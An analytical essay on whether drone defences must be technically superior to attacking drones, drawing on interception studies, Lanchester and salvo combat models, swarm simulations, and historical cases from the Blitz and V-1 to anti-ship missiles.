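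The clearest statement of the advantage a defending drone might need comes from *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the interceptor has enough thrust to carry its own weight and still exceed the target's greatest acceleration. The paper proves that its guidance method works under this and other assumptions. According to the paper, most earlier studies gave the interceptor no performance advantage, but they used targets that flew at constant speed or in fairly regular circles. The paper's own interceptor, a winged quadcopter that outperforms an ordinary one, hit erratically manoeuvring targets at distances of up to 138 metres. The proof does not show that an interceptor without superior thrust must fail, but it is easy to see why an equally agile defender would struggle against a target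 that keeps dodging.

Dodging has drawbacks for the attacker, though. A Shahed with a 50-kilogram warhead can't manoeuvre like a racing drone, and every detour burns fuel and keeps it over defended territory for longer. It would also need sensors to notice the interceptor, and it must eventually fly to its target however much it dodges on the way.

A defender can exploit this by blocking the attacker's path instead of chasing it. In *Project SCOUT* (2026), an autonomous drone moved to stay between an approaching drone and the area it was protecting. This takes much less speed than pursuit. If the defender is ten metres from the asset and the attacker is a hundred metres from it, the defender needs only a tenth of the attacker's sideways speed to stay between them. The advantage shrinks as the attacker closes in. The evidence so far is slight, because the researchers tested against only one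 manually piloted drone, in a 40-metre hall, and did not measure a success rate.

A gun can also wait for a drone to come close, where it is easier to hit. A gun with a radar can allow for the drone's steady motion, so it misses only by the amount that this motion changes while the bullet is in flight. With the acceleration given in *Drone Wars Endgame*, a forum essay on future autonomous armies, the miss is about 19 metres at a kilometre but less than one metre at 200 metres. The essay argued that unguided bullets can't hit a drone that changes direction at random. A fast bullet takes about 0.8 seconds to travel a kilometre, and by the essay's estimate the drone moves 50 metres in that time. That overstates the problem, because the 50 metres includes steady motion that the gun can allow for. In a December 2025 update, the essay conceded that guns with radars could work, especially in defence.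 It also predicted that well-protected defenders would have the advantage when two autonomous forces were roughly matched.

### Decoys, birds and airliners

Many of the drones Russia launches carry no significant warhead. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, about 40%, were decoys. Air Force Times cites a lower estimate for decoys, about a third, and describes them as foam-and-plywood models meant to use up interceptors and overload detection.

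At Anokhin's proportions of decoys to armed drones, a defender who can't tell them apart has to stop about 1.7 drones for every armed one. The defender therefore needs more interceptors or better sensors on the ground, but not necessarily a more advanced drone. A decoy also has to resemble an armed drone closely enough to fool the sensors, and the closer the resemblance, the less money it is likely to save the attacker.

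Where civilian aircraft are flying, extra interceptors make a fatal mistake more likely. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so its crews can treat an unknown object as hostile more readily than crews around a busy airport can. Identification is harder for a country at peace. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, reports that Latvia could not challenge repeated incursions in May 2026 by drones that turned out to be Ukrainian. Russian jamming had probably diverted them. Airliners broadcast their identity, which helps, but a friendly country's stray drones may not.

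Mistakes also happen at close range. In one of van Hamersveld and colleagues' flight tests, the interceptor's camera detected a bird or another aircraft, the people supervising the test also mistook it for the target, and the interceptor began chasing it.

### When a few leaks are enough

If a defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping each of 100 drones, ten will get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 100 is about one in 38,000. To have an even chance of stopping them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.3% per drone, because 0.993 to the power of 100 is roughly one half. Against ten drones, about 93.3% would be enough.

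Ukraine's results have been close to the 90% in this example. Its defence ministry counted 5,833 of 6,462 drones intercepted or suppressed in March 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, which adds that other sources put the rate closer to 80%. Even on the ministry's figures, about 20 drones a day were neither intercepted nor suppressed, though some may have been decoys. When the rate is this high, a small fall lets through a much larger share of drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July 2026, leading to 160 additional hits on infrastructure. That fall of 3.3 percentage points increased the share getting through by a third.

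Modris Kairišs, a Latvian major who heads his country's centre for autonomous systems, told Ruitenberg that drones are "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them. His reason was the same as the argument's, that interceptors have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

But each interceptor can succeed less than 99.3% of the time if the defender can make more than one attempt at each drone. Two independent attempts at 90% each stop 99% of drones, and three stop 99.9%, which gives a 90% chance of stopping all 100. Allowing two attempts at each of 100 drones takes about 110 interceptors if the defender can wait to see whether the first one misses, and 200 if it must send both at once. Earlier warning therefore saves interceptors, and extra interceptors can partly make up for late warning.

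The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Fog, jamming or a gap in radar coverage can defeat the second interceptor for the same reason as the first, and a drone that nobody detects faces no attempts. Defenders usually address this by combining different kinds of defence, so that a single weakness doesn't affect all of them.

### Short flights and small warheads

Interceptors can outpace an ordinary Shahed partly because they carry little and fly short distances. The Zerov-8's warhead weighs at most half a kilogram. An even smaller interceptor, the Swedish K100XR, weighs about one pound, is a foot long and flies faster than 220 miles per hour (354 km/h), according to *This 1-pound drone killer is the size of a Subway sandwich* (Cawley, 2026). That is nearly twice the speed of an ordinary Shahed.

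The attacker can respond by fitting a jet engine, as Russia has done. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* puts the Geran-4's speed at 500 to 600 km/h and mentions that a Ukrainian interceptor, the Bullet, has received a chemical accelerator to chase it. The Griffen, the interceptor in the press release about reaction times, is also jet-powered and was designed for these faster targets, though the first drone it shot down in combat was an ordinary propeller-driven Geran-2. Fighter aircraft can easily catch jet drones but are too expensive to use against every drone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that at least 80% of the jet drones were being intercepted, with F-16s playing an important part, but that he was still waiting for a cheap interceptor that factories could mass-produce (Militarnyi, *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles*, 2026).

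Defenders can also leave their heaviest and most expensive equipment on the ground. One radar with mains power and a large computer can guide many interceptors, whereas an attacking drone must carry everything it needs. Defenders know the terrain and can choose positions with a clear view. RUSI's *Four Years On* describes deep belts of cheap short-range weapons, operated by mobile teams, as Ukraine's first line of defence. These belts now counter most Geran drones, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026), which draws on the same research. Much of that success comes from the number and placement of the weapons.

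### How far interceptors can fly themselves

A defending swarm needs interceptors that can find and hit their targets without a pilot for each one. As of late 2026, most still depend on people. Lange (2026), a practitioner who writes a newsletter on military technology, describes how the partly automated ones work. A pilot flies the interceptor until its onboard software recognises the target with enough confidence and locks on. The pilot then starts the final approach, which engineers call terminal guidance, or the interceptor starts it itself if jamming has cut the link.

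Some newer interceptors are more automated. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that one had shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the engagement automated. The operator selected the target with one click, and the drone flew to it and steered itself in. The 95% is the share of the process that the machine carried out, not its success rate. Euromaidan Press, which carried the announcement, reported one successful trial and no failures, but did not give the total number of attempts.

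Lange is sceptical of such announcements. In an October 2026 note posted as techwars (2026), Lange wrote that interceptors bring down very few target drones or none at most demonstrations, and that Ukraine employs thousands of interceptor pilots and crews because autonomy is difficult. Lange gave no figures and used the note to advertise a forthcoming series on the failings of battlefield AI, so these claims need support from other sources.

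Published tests are more encouraging than the note, but they involve very few flights. At the Latvian range in May 2026, Ruitenberg saw or heard of six attempts by three companies' interceptors, four of them successful. The first company's interceptor missed and later hit, the second's hit, missed and then hit again, and the third's hit on the one attempt described. The third, the Blaze, follows its target without a pilot, but an operator decides whether to detonate the warhead.

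The flight tests by van Hamersveld and colleagues are better documented. Their interceptor passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight. The researchers also counted three successes in six attempts against a real aircraft whose pilot tried to evade the interceptor. All three were near approaches, because the pilots took over to prevent a collision. The researchers estimated the distances from video at roughly three, six and eight metres, but their simulations counted only an approach within three metres as a hit. The target flew at about 15 metres per second, less than a third of a Shahed's speed, and a person had to point the interceptor at it before the software took control.

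If autonomous interceptors succeed about half the time, a defender would need around seven independent attempts on each drone for a 99.3% chance of stopping it. Human pilots can succeed more often, but each can fly only one interceptor at a time. Suppose a raid of 100 drones takes ten minutes to cross the defended area and each engagement takes five. The 110 attempts in the earlier example would need 55 crews, all in the right place. Reliable autonomy would largely remove the limit of one interceptor per pilot.

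A drone attacking a fixed target can reach it with navigation methods that are decades old, but the interceptor needs software that can recognise and hit a moving object in bad light, rain or cloud. This is probably the best evidence that defence must lag attack, because the defender needs more advanced technology than the attacker, and that technology isn't ready yet. For now Ukraine uses human pilots instead, so it still has some defence, but it needs pilots and time to train them.

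### When only a better drone will do

Hitting an evading target is the only one of the defender's problems that directly requires a more capable drone, and only if the defender relies on drones to chase the target. The interceptor must then be more agile and better guided than its target, and faster if it has to attack from behind. Against a drone that flies a straight stored route, it needs good guidance but no advantage in agility. More interceptors can make up for the attacker's choice of target and for most decoys, and earlier warning can make up for the defender's late start. Stopping a drone that gets past the first interceptor requires both, since a second attempt takes another interceptor and enough time to use it.

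A defender may be unable to use these remedies because it has no room to move its sensors outwards or too few crews to attempt every drone twice. It may then turn to a better interceptor, but in the geometry above, extra speed helps least when the warning is shortest. With 10 kilometres of warning and a 60-second delay, doubling the interceptor's speed leaves the defenders six seconds after a miss instead of four.

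## How large a lead do defenders need in simulations?

A model of one interceptor chasing one drone leaves out the main difficulty of fighting a swarm, that many drones arrive together and each loss changes the odds for the rest. Military analysts have modelled fights between groups since the First World War. Their older equations count the forces on each side but ignore their positions, while recent simulations track every drone's movement. When the two sides have equal numbers, the lead that defenders need in these models ranges from none to about twice the attackers' weapon range.

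### Lanchester's laws

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known of the older equations in 1916. Suppose that A attackers and D defenders are shooting at each other, and that everyone can see a target and aim at it. Each attacker destroys defenders at a rate a, and each defender destroys attackers at a rate d. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives equations of this form:

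A′ = −dD

D′ = −aA

A′ and D′ are the rates at which the two forces change. The quantity aA² − dD² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, a result known as Lanchester's square law, and the sides are evenly matched when aA² equals dD². Numbers matter more than fire rate because a larger force both shoots more and gives the enemy more targets. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that a force must be more than four times as effective to stop an army twice its size.

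If 50 attackers meet 40 equally good defenders, 30 attackers remain when the last defender is destroyed. The defenders could have forced a draw with ten more drones or 1.56 times the fire rate. A draw is enough for them because it leaves no attackers.

If neither side can pick out individual targets, both have to fire into an area. Each side's rate of loss is then proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers (A′ = −dAD and D′ = −aAD), and the sides are evenly matched when aA equals dD. Doubling the number of defenders is now worth only as much as doubling their fire rate. *Lanchester combat models* adds that unaimed fire becomes less effective in proportion to the area the enemy is spread over. A dispersed swarm therefore gains a good deal against defenders who know roughly where it is but can't track individual drones.

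Lanchester assumed that both sides are trying to destroy each other. Under either of his laws, defenders with as many drones as the attackers don't need better ones. But a one-way attack drone doesn't shoot at the defenders and only has to get past them.

### When a wave is too large

Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model in 1995 for battles between ships armed with missiles. It suits drone raids better, because it compares the number of weapons that arrive in one wave with the number the defence can stop. The number of defending ships lost to one salvo is

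L = v × (αA − zD)

A is the number of attacking ships and α the number of missiles each fires accurately. D is the number of defending ships, z the number of missiles each can intercept, and v the fraction of a ship that one hit destroys. L cannot fall below zero or exceed D. Both fleets fire at once, so the attackers' losses follow from the same formula with the roles exchanged. For a drone raid, one can leave out the return fire and treat αA as the number of drones that would hit if none were intercepted.

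Suppose that five sites protect each other, that each can stop eight drones per wave, and that four hits destroy a site.

| Drones in the wave | Stopped | Getting through | Leakage | Sites destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 44 | 40 | 4 | 9% | 1 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 5 |

Every drone beyond the fortieth gets through, so 40 drones do no damage and 60 destroy every site. Smaller attacks can also destroy every site if the attacker can repeat them. In a series of 44-drone waves, the first destroys one site. The second meets the four remaining sites, which stop 32 drones, and the other 12 destroy three more sites. The third wave destroys the last one. The defender could have stopped every drone in these waves by raising each site's capacity from eight to nine, or by adding a sixth site.

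Real defences fail less abruptly. Later versions of the model make interceptions random, so some drones get through even below the limit. The defender still needs a large enough total of z multiplied by D, which it can reach with mediocre interceptors if it has enough of them.

### Forty drones against forty

Neither model includes movement, which decided the outcome when Abram Clark of the Naval Postgraduate School and five colleagues simulated two swarms for *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. Their attackers fly towards one valuable asset, and the defenders take off from it to meet them. Every drone can fire repeatedly. It shoots at the nearest enemy and is less likely to succeed at longer range. The defenders head for the centre of the attacking group. The attackers steer around any defender that comes within six units, which don't correspond to real metres.

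In one run, each side had 40 drones with the same flight performance, fire rate and weapon range. Lanchester's laws predict a draw, but the attackers destroyed all 40 defenders and the asset. They did this by spreading out, flying around the defenders and drawing them into a chase from behind. The two sides differed only in that the attackers avoided enemy drones and the defenders did not.

The researchers then tried about 5,000 combinations of numbers, fire rates and ranges, each from five random starting positions, and fitted a formula to the results. It expresses the strength of an attack as an effective number of attackers, E:

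E = K × A × (a/d)^0.6

K = 5 × e^(−1.8 × Rd/Ra)

A, a and d mean the same as in Lanchester's laws. Rd and Ra are the ranges of the defenders' and attackers' weapons, and K converts their ratio into a multiplier. The expression for K holds only when the defenders' range is more than about 0.6 times the attackers'. The researchers put the minimum number of defenders at about twice E.

When both sides have equal weapons, K is 0.83, so 50 attackers count as 41 and the defender needs about 83 drones. If the defender has only 50 drones, they must fire about 2.3 times as fast as the attackers' drones or reach 1.28 times as far.

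The exponent of 0.6 is close to the 0.5 in Lanchester's square law for aimed fire, under which the number of defenders needed for a draw is A × (a/d)^0.5. Under his law for unaimed fire, the number is A × (a/d). In the simulation, as under the square law, adding drones helps more than increasing their fire rate. Increasing their range, which Lanchester left out, helps even more. Doubling the defenders' fire rate reduces the number needed from 83 to 55, but doubling their range reduces it to 14.

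The paper illustrates this with a choice between two defending drones, again facing 50 attackers. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two thirds of their range, and the other matches them in both rate of fire and range. By the formula, the defender needs 99 of the first or 83 of the second. The faster-firing drone is therefore the better purchase only if it costs at least a sixth less than the other.

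### How many leaks are acceptable

The recommendation of twice E is less safe than it appears. If the logarithm in the researchers' fitted curve is a natural one, the share of attackers that survive is

1 / (1 + (D/E)²)

When D is twice E, one fifth of the attackers, or ten of the 50, would survive, but the researchers count the defence as having failed if even one does. They fitted the curve to find the point at which the battle turns. Its exact shape hardly affects that point, so the curve may overstate the number of survivors at its lower end. If the curve is right, though, D must be seven times E to reduce the survivors to one in 50.

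| Defenders' weapons compared with the attackers' | Defenders needed at 2E | Defenders needed at 7E |
|---|---|---|
| Same fire rate, two thirds of the range | 151 | 527 |
| Same fire rate, same range | 83 | 289 |
| Twice the fire rate, same range | 55 | 191 |
| Same fire rate, 1.5 times the range | 34 | 118 |
| Same fire rate, twice the range | 14 | 48 |

A defender with 50 drones needs 28% more range than the attackers if it can let ten of them through, and nearly twice their range if it can let only one through. To get the same result from fire rate alone, the defenders would have to shoot about 19 times as fast. That figure is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested no advantage greater than fourfold.

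### The critical range

Below the critical weapon range, the attackers' effective number grows by a factor of 10 to 100, though another passage in the paper gives 100 to 1,000. Even on the lower estimate, 830 to 8,300 defenders would be needed, compared with 83 when weapons are equal.

The likely reason is that the attackers keep their distance. In the study's weapons formula, a defender with a range of six units has 32% of its point-blank effect on a target six units away. At that same distance, a defender with a range of four has 13% of its point-blank effect, and one with a range of two has 0.3%. Defenders with very short-range weapons rarely get a useful shot, so adding more of them achieves little.

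This result is the best support in the simulations for the claim that defending drones must be technically superior, because no realistic number of extra drones makes up for too little range. But the range defenders needed was the same whatever the range of the attackers' weapons. It seems to depend on how widely the attackers swerve, although the researchers did not vary that distance. Defenders in this model need weapons that reach far enough, which might take no newer technology than the attackers have. The attackers could respond by swerving more widely, which would lengthen their flight.

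The defenders' tactics may also exaggerate the advantage they need. They all fly at the middle of a group that is splitting up to avoid them, and none stays near the asset. Defenders that each targeted a different attacker, or that waited near the asset, would probably need less of an advantage.

The formula doesn't apply to a raid by Shaheds. These drones don't shoot at interceptors, so their fire rate a is zero. E is then zero as well, which would mean the defender needs no drones.

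### Better tactics with the same drones

Other researchers kept the drones the same and changed the defenders' tactics. Allen's best tactics stopped every evasive intruder in 96.8% of simulated raids. The simplest rule, under which each defender chases the nearest intruder, did so in only 14.6% of raids, although it stopped 80% of intruders on average. The rule lets several defenders chase one intruder while another flies on unopposed.

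A better rule gives the defence full credit for sending a first defender after an intruder and only a tenth as much for sending a second. This change alone raised the success rate to 94.6%. In the worst raid under each rule, intruders reached 80% of the assets with the nearest-target rule and 25% with the better one.

The remaining gain came from differential game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side keeps adjusting its movements to the other's. The defenders plan against an opponent who steers to make interception as hard as possible, and they revise the plan as the raid develops. These tactics are much more sophisticated than the assignment rule but added only about two percentage points, compared with 80 from the rule. In the worst raid under these tactics, the defenders also lost 25% of the assets.

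Allen's defenders had several advantages. They numbered 10 to 16 against 8 to 12 intruders, were never outnumbered, and flew about 50% faster on average. The intruders couldn't see the defenders and turned aside only one to three times, at moments fixed in advance. A central computer on the defending side tracked every drone and could always communicate with the defenders. The simulation also ran in one-second steps and used a lenient test for hits. A defender closing from directly behind at 25 metres per second scored a hit from about 75 metres away, while real interceptors have to come within a few metres.

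Allen left out intruders faster than the defenders because the simulation could not represent high-speed, head-on interceptions realistically. So the study shows how much tactics help defenders who are already faster, but not whether tactics can replace a speed advantage.

### When the defenders cannot see everything

Imperfect sensing can let more attackers through, even when defenders are much faster. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated six defenders protecting a zone against ten attackers. The defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers, and each could make more than one interception. With perfect sensing, they stopped 99.9% of attackers. When sensors were noisy and more likely to miss distant drones, they stopped 85.6%. Each figure is an average over 5,000 runs.

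A defence with an independent 85.6% chance of stopping each of ten attackers would stop all ten in 21% of raids. A separate test used slightly faster defenders and ran each method 100 times. The defenders stopped all ten attackers in 23% of runs when they worked out the best overall matching of defenders to targets, and in 7% when they used a greedy rule to choose targets.

Pandey and Muniraj also switched off other parts of their software one at a time. The part that predicted how the risk from each attacker would develop took most of the computing time, but removing it left the success rate at 23%. Ranking attackers only by how soon they would arrive gave 26%, which is not a clear difference with so few runs. As in Allen's study, sensible assignment produced most of the benefit. Extra speed did not reliably help either, since a defender can't use its speed against an undetected drone.

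### Too many places to defend

A city has so many targets that its defenders must choose where to wait. Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, modelled this choice on street maps of 80 real cities, usually with four drones on each side. Their method divides a city into neighbourhoods, eight for each defending drone, and assigns the drones to them partly at random so that the attacker can't predict where the gaps will be. It assumes the attacker will respond in the best possible way.

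In this model the defenders are no faster than the attackers, and they can locate an attacking drone only after it has struck once. But the attackers cannot see the defenders, and any meeting destroys the attacker and leaves the defender unharmed.

When targets had random values, the method reduced the defender's expected loss by a factor of 2.84 compared with a greedy rule. In six cities where security experts judged what mattered most, the average gain was 34%. The greedy rule did better in one of the six until the researchers refined their approximation. The gain did not clearly depend on whether attackers had half as many drones as defenders, the same number or twice as many.

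These figures compare two ways of using the same drones and do not measure how much of the city would survive. With four defenders for 32 neighbourhoods, most neighbourhoods are unguarded at any moment. Calculating the plan for the largest city also took three and a half hours, so a city would have to prepare its plan before the raid.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) simulated 50 drones attacking a defence of four fixed weapons, rather than a defending swarm. A program trained by trial and error chose which drone each weapon should engage. Over 500 simulated attacks, it reduced average damage to 40.7% of the possible maximum, from 52.1% under a hand-written rule, and kept the weapons in use 63% of the time instead of 55%. The drones followed preset routes and never reacted, yet they still did this much damage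 because better choices could not make up for the shortage of weapons.

### How much hardware can software replace?

Software helps most when the defenders would otherwise waste their drones. In Allen's simulation, assigning defenders sensibly cut the share of intruders getting through from 20% to 1%. On the curve fitted by Clark and colleagues, the same reduction would take about five times as many defenders, or weapons with nearly twice the range. This comparison combines two quite different simulations and relies on the doubtful end of the curve, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

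Most of this gain comes from no longer sending several drones at one target, and the defender can make that change only once. After that, better software adds much less, and Allen's game-theoretic tactics reduced average leakage only from about 1.0% to 0.9%. A real air defence that already assigns targets sensibly should improve by an amount closer to this small reduction than to the initial gain. Better software also can't help against drones that stay beyond the range of the defenders' weapons, and it did not make up for missed detections or for having only four weapons.

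Attackers can improve their software too, but none of these simulations pits well-coordinated defenders against equally good attackers that can see them and react. That would be the fairest test of whether defending drones must be superior. In the 40-against-40 battle, the attackers reacted to the defenders and won, but the defenders used crude tactics. In the studies with clever defenders, the attackers could not see the defenders they were trying to avoid. For now, the best available estimate for equal drones that shoot at each other is 83 defenders for every 50 attackers. That is probably too high for a defender with good tactics, and it may be far too low for one that must stop every attacker.

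## How long did defences take to catch up with earlier weapons?

Simulations can estimate how many drones a defender needs, but not how long it takes to build them, train crews and deploy everything. Earlier weapons offer some evidence on that. Each lag below runs from when the new weapon first did serious damage in war to when the defender had enough working equipment to stop most attacks or to inflict losses too heavy for the attacker to continue. Historians could reasonably choose other dates, which would change some of the lags by years.

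### The bomber, by day and by night

Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, made the most famous claim that defence was hopeless when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" (*A Fear for the Future*, 1932). He argued that an air force defending a large town would have to divide the surrounding air into sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, and that no possible number of fighters could find bombers crossing 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog. He concluded that a country could protect itself only by bombing the enemy harder. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which both government and opposition accepted the claim. Baldwin took it as a reason to match other countries' air forces, while the Labour Party took it as proof that doing so was futile.

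Radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, largely solved the problem of finding the bombers. *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), a report by the wartime head of Fighter Command, gives the main coastal stations an average range of about 80 miles. A bomber flying at 250 miles per hour took about 19 minutes to cover that distance, so the fighters could wait on the ground until they knew where to go. The main stations missed aircraft below 1,000 feet, so smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles filled the gap. Volunteers tracked the raids over land by eye and ear. Staff combined these reports on map tables and directed the fighters by radio. Dowding wrote that the system took about four years to build, and it was working when the large daylight raids began in July 1940.

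British fighters were not generally better than German ones. Spitfires were at least as good at first, but Hurricanes were falling behind. In trials, six Hurricanes averaged about 305 miles per hour, which was still enough to catch most bombers. Lack of numbers brought the defence closest to failing. At the outbreak of war Dowding had the equivalent of 34 squadrons, against an official estimate that the country needed 52. During the battle, losses left most squadrons fit only to fight unescorted bombers.

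At night the pilots could not see the bombers, and the control system was too inaccurate to guide fighters close to them. *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948) reports that the defences claimed only 79 night bombers in two months of autumn 1940, about 0.5 per cent of the flights. On 14 November nearly 500 aircraft attacked Coventry and killed 380 people. British fighters flew 123 sorties that night without one conclusive fight.

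The air force had expected night raids and had been developing radar for fighters, with interruptions, since 1936. But this radar could detect a bomber at most three and a half miles away, so controllers on the ground needed a more precise radar to bring the fighter within range. The new ground sets arrived in early 1941, and by March the night fighters were having real success. On 10 May the defenders claimed to have shot down 28 of more than 500 aircraft, or about 5%. Moonlight helped a lot, since pilots of single-engined fighters without radar made at least 19 of the 28 claims.

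Even then, about 95 of every 100 bombers got through. The defence could still wear the attacker down because the same bombers and crews had to fly again. At a loss of 5% per raid, only 36% of crews survive 20 raids, compared with 90% at a loss of 0.5%. One-way attack drones fly only once, so losing 5% of them on the way would matter little to the attacker.

Nobody knows whether rising losses would have ended the night raids, because in May 1941 Germany moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. By then the raids had killed more than 40,000 people in Britain.

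### The V-1 flying bomb

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that flew a preset course and exploded where it came down, much as a Shahed does. The first crossed the English Channel on 13 June 1944, and the main attack on London began two days later. *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948), a report by the commander of the defence, gives the results for each phase.

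| Period | Bombs reported | Brought down | Reached the target area |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to mid-July 1944 | 2,934 | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Mid-July to early September 1944 | 3,791 | 58.6% | 28.2% |
| September 1944 to January 1945 | 638 | 63.2% | 10.5% |
| March 1945 | 125 | 72.8% | 10.4% |

The British had started planning in December 1943, assuming that attacks might begin in February. Allied bombers wrecked most of the original launch sites, which probably gained the defenders some months. The Germans replaced them with simpler sites that were harder to find. The final British plan called for 288 heavy and 282 light anti-aircraft guns around London and Bristol. By mid-August Hill was using 800 heavy guns and 1,100 of the main type of light gun.

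Speed was the fighters' main problem. The bombs crossed the coast at about 340 miles per hour, and only the fastest fighters could catch them. Mechanics made the fighters up to 30 miles per hour faster by removing armour and paint, polishing the surfaces and boosting the engines. Over land, a pilot had about five minutes to find a bomb and shoot it down before reaching the guns. Fighters still accounted for 883 of the 1,192 bombs brought down by 13 July.

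The bombs could not dodge, but the guns still destroyed less than 10% of those they engaged, according to *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, a study by Alexander, an RAF officer. The bombs flew too high for the light guns and too low for the heavy ones, which turned too slowly. The guns also stood inland, where hills would have shielded their radar from German jamming, but the Germans never jammed it. Crews often had to hold fire to avoid hitting British fighters.

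On 13 July Hill ordered all the guns to the coast without first asking the Air Ministry. About 23,000 people moved with them within a week. There the radar had a clear view, and the crews could use proximity fuses, which were too dangerous over towns. These fuses explode a shell when it passes near its target, and Alexander cites an estimate that they were seven times as lethal against V-1s as the old ones. The crews were also getting new American radar, better aiming computers and guns that turned by electric power.

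At first the results got worse. In the six days after the move, 204 of 473 bombs reached London, because the new gun belt split the fighters' patrol area in two. But the guns' success rate rose to 17% of the bombs they engaged, and in the following weeks to 24%, 27%, 40%, 55%, 60% and 74%. On 28 August the defences brought down 90 of the 97 bombs that approached, and four reached London. A few days later Allied armies captured the launch sites in France.

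The defence against the V-1 took about two months to become effective. V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, roughly half of them in the first five weeks. New technology, better organisation and larger numbers all helped, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The new fuses could do little until the guns moved to the coast, where the old fuses would have achieved far less. However, most of the improvement came from guns placed in the bombs' path, and little from faster fighters.

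Germany then launched V-1s from aircraft over the North Sea, which let the bombs bypass the guns. On Christmas Eve 1944, about 50 aircraft launched bombs towards Manchester. All 30 bombs that came within range of the reporting system crossed the coast, killing 37 people. Hill could not put guns along the whole east coast, and he thought that more raids from unexpected directions would have had some success. The defence worked by then but was in the wrong place, which is an example of slow coverage.

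The V-1 campaign cost the defenders 3.8 times what Germany spent, according to a wartime British study quoted by Skylighters, a website about an American searchlight unit. Bombing the launch sites and other targets made up about half of the defenders' cost, and damage and lost production made up most of the rest. Fighters and ground defences together cost only 0.46 times what Germany spent. If the study is right, shooting down V-1s was cheap for the defender, unlike shooting down a Shahed with an expensive missile.

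### Torpedo boats and destroyers

In the 1870s navies began to arm small, fast boats with self-propelled torpedoes. A boat that cost a small fraction as much as a battleship could now sink one, and some French naval thinkers hoped that large numbers of these boats would offset Britain's bigger fleet. Russian boats sank a Turkish steamer with such torpedoes in January 1878. In 1891, during Chile's civil war, two larger torpedo vessels sank the ironclad Blanco Encalada.

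Navies responded to torpedo boats with searchlights, nets and quick-firing guns during the 1880s. Britain also built torpedo gunboats to hunt the boats, but the gunboats were too slow. In 1892 it ordered ships called torpedo boat destroyers, which were larger than torpedo boats. One of the first, HMS Havock, reached about 26 knots in trials the following year. The Royal Navy had several dozen destroyers by the late 1890s, almost 20 years after the attack of 1878.

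Of the five cases, the destroyer best fits the claim that a defence must be superior to the weapon it counters, because it had to be faster and better armed than the torpedo boat. But it did not need a later generation of technology. The same shipyards built both kinds of vessel, and much of the destroyer's advantage came from its larger size, which left room for bigger engines and guns.

The big navies lost few ships during the long delay, mainly because they fought few wars in those years. But the delay made them more cautious about keeping battleships close to an enemy's coast. Destroyers also carried torpedoes and soon took over the torpedo boat's attacking role. In February 1904 Japanese destroyers damaged three Russian warships in a surprise attack on Port Arthur. Submarines then became torpedo carriers that destroyers could not see, and for several years navies had no good defence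 against them.

### Missiles against ships

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats near Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of the crew. Four years later Indian boats used the same missile to sink a Pakistani destroyer and a minesweeper off Karachi.

Israel had begun to develop missile boats before it lost the Eilat. It equipped them with jammers and chaff, clouds of metal strips that look like a ship on a missile's radar. In October 1973 these boats sank five Syrian vessels off Latakia and, two nights later, three Egyptian missile boats off Baltim. The Egyptians and Syrians fired about 50 Styx missiles during the war without hitting an Israeli boat. Israel's Gabriel missile had only about half the range of the Styx, so the Israeli boats had to get through enemy fire before they could launch their own missiles.

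Weapon range mattered so much in the simulation by Clark and colleagues that a fleet with half the enemy's range would have been in serious trouble. But the simulated drones could not deceive each other. Israel countered a longer-range weapon by making it miss, which required advanced electronics but not a better missile.

Other navies took longer. In 1982 an Argentine Exocet missile, which flew just above the waves, fatally damaged the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Britain already had Sea Wolf, a short-range missile that could shoot down other missiles, but only on a few ships, which did not include Sheffield. The American frigate USS Stark had chaff and an automatic gun when two Iraqi Exocets hit it in 1987, but the crew used neither, and 37 sailors died. During the 1991 Gulf War, HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile heading towards an American battleship. The large navies fitted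 such defences widely in the 1980s, about 15 to 20 years after the loss of the Eilat.

### Ballistic missiles

The German V-2 rocket first hit London on 8 September 1944, just as defences against the V-1 had begun to work. It reached London from the Netherlands in less than five minutes and fell many times faster than any bomber could fly. General Frederick Pile, who commanded the British guns, wanted to fire a barrage into its path. Scientists estimated in March 1945 that 400 rounds would give at best a one in thirty chance of a hit, so the guns would have needed about 12,000 rounds for each rocket destroyed. The Chiefs of Staff rejected the plan, and the defenders never shot down a V-2. They could only attack the launch areas and supply lines, with little lasting effect.

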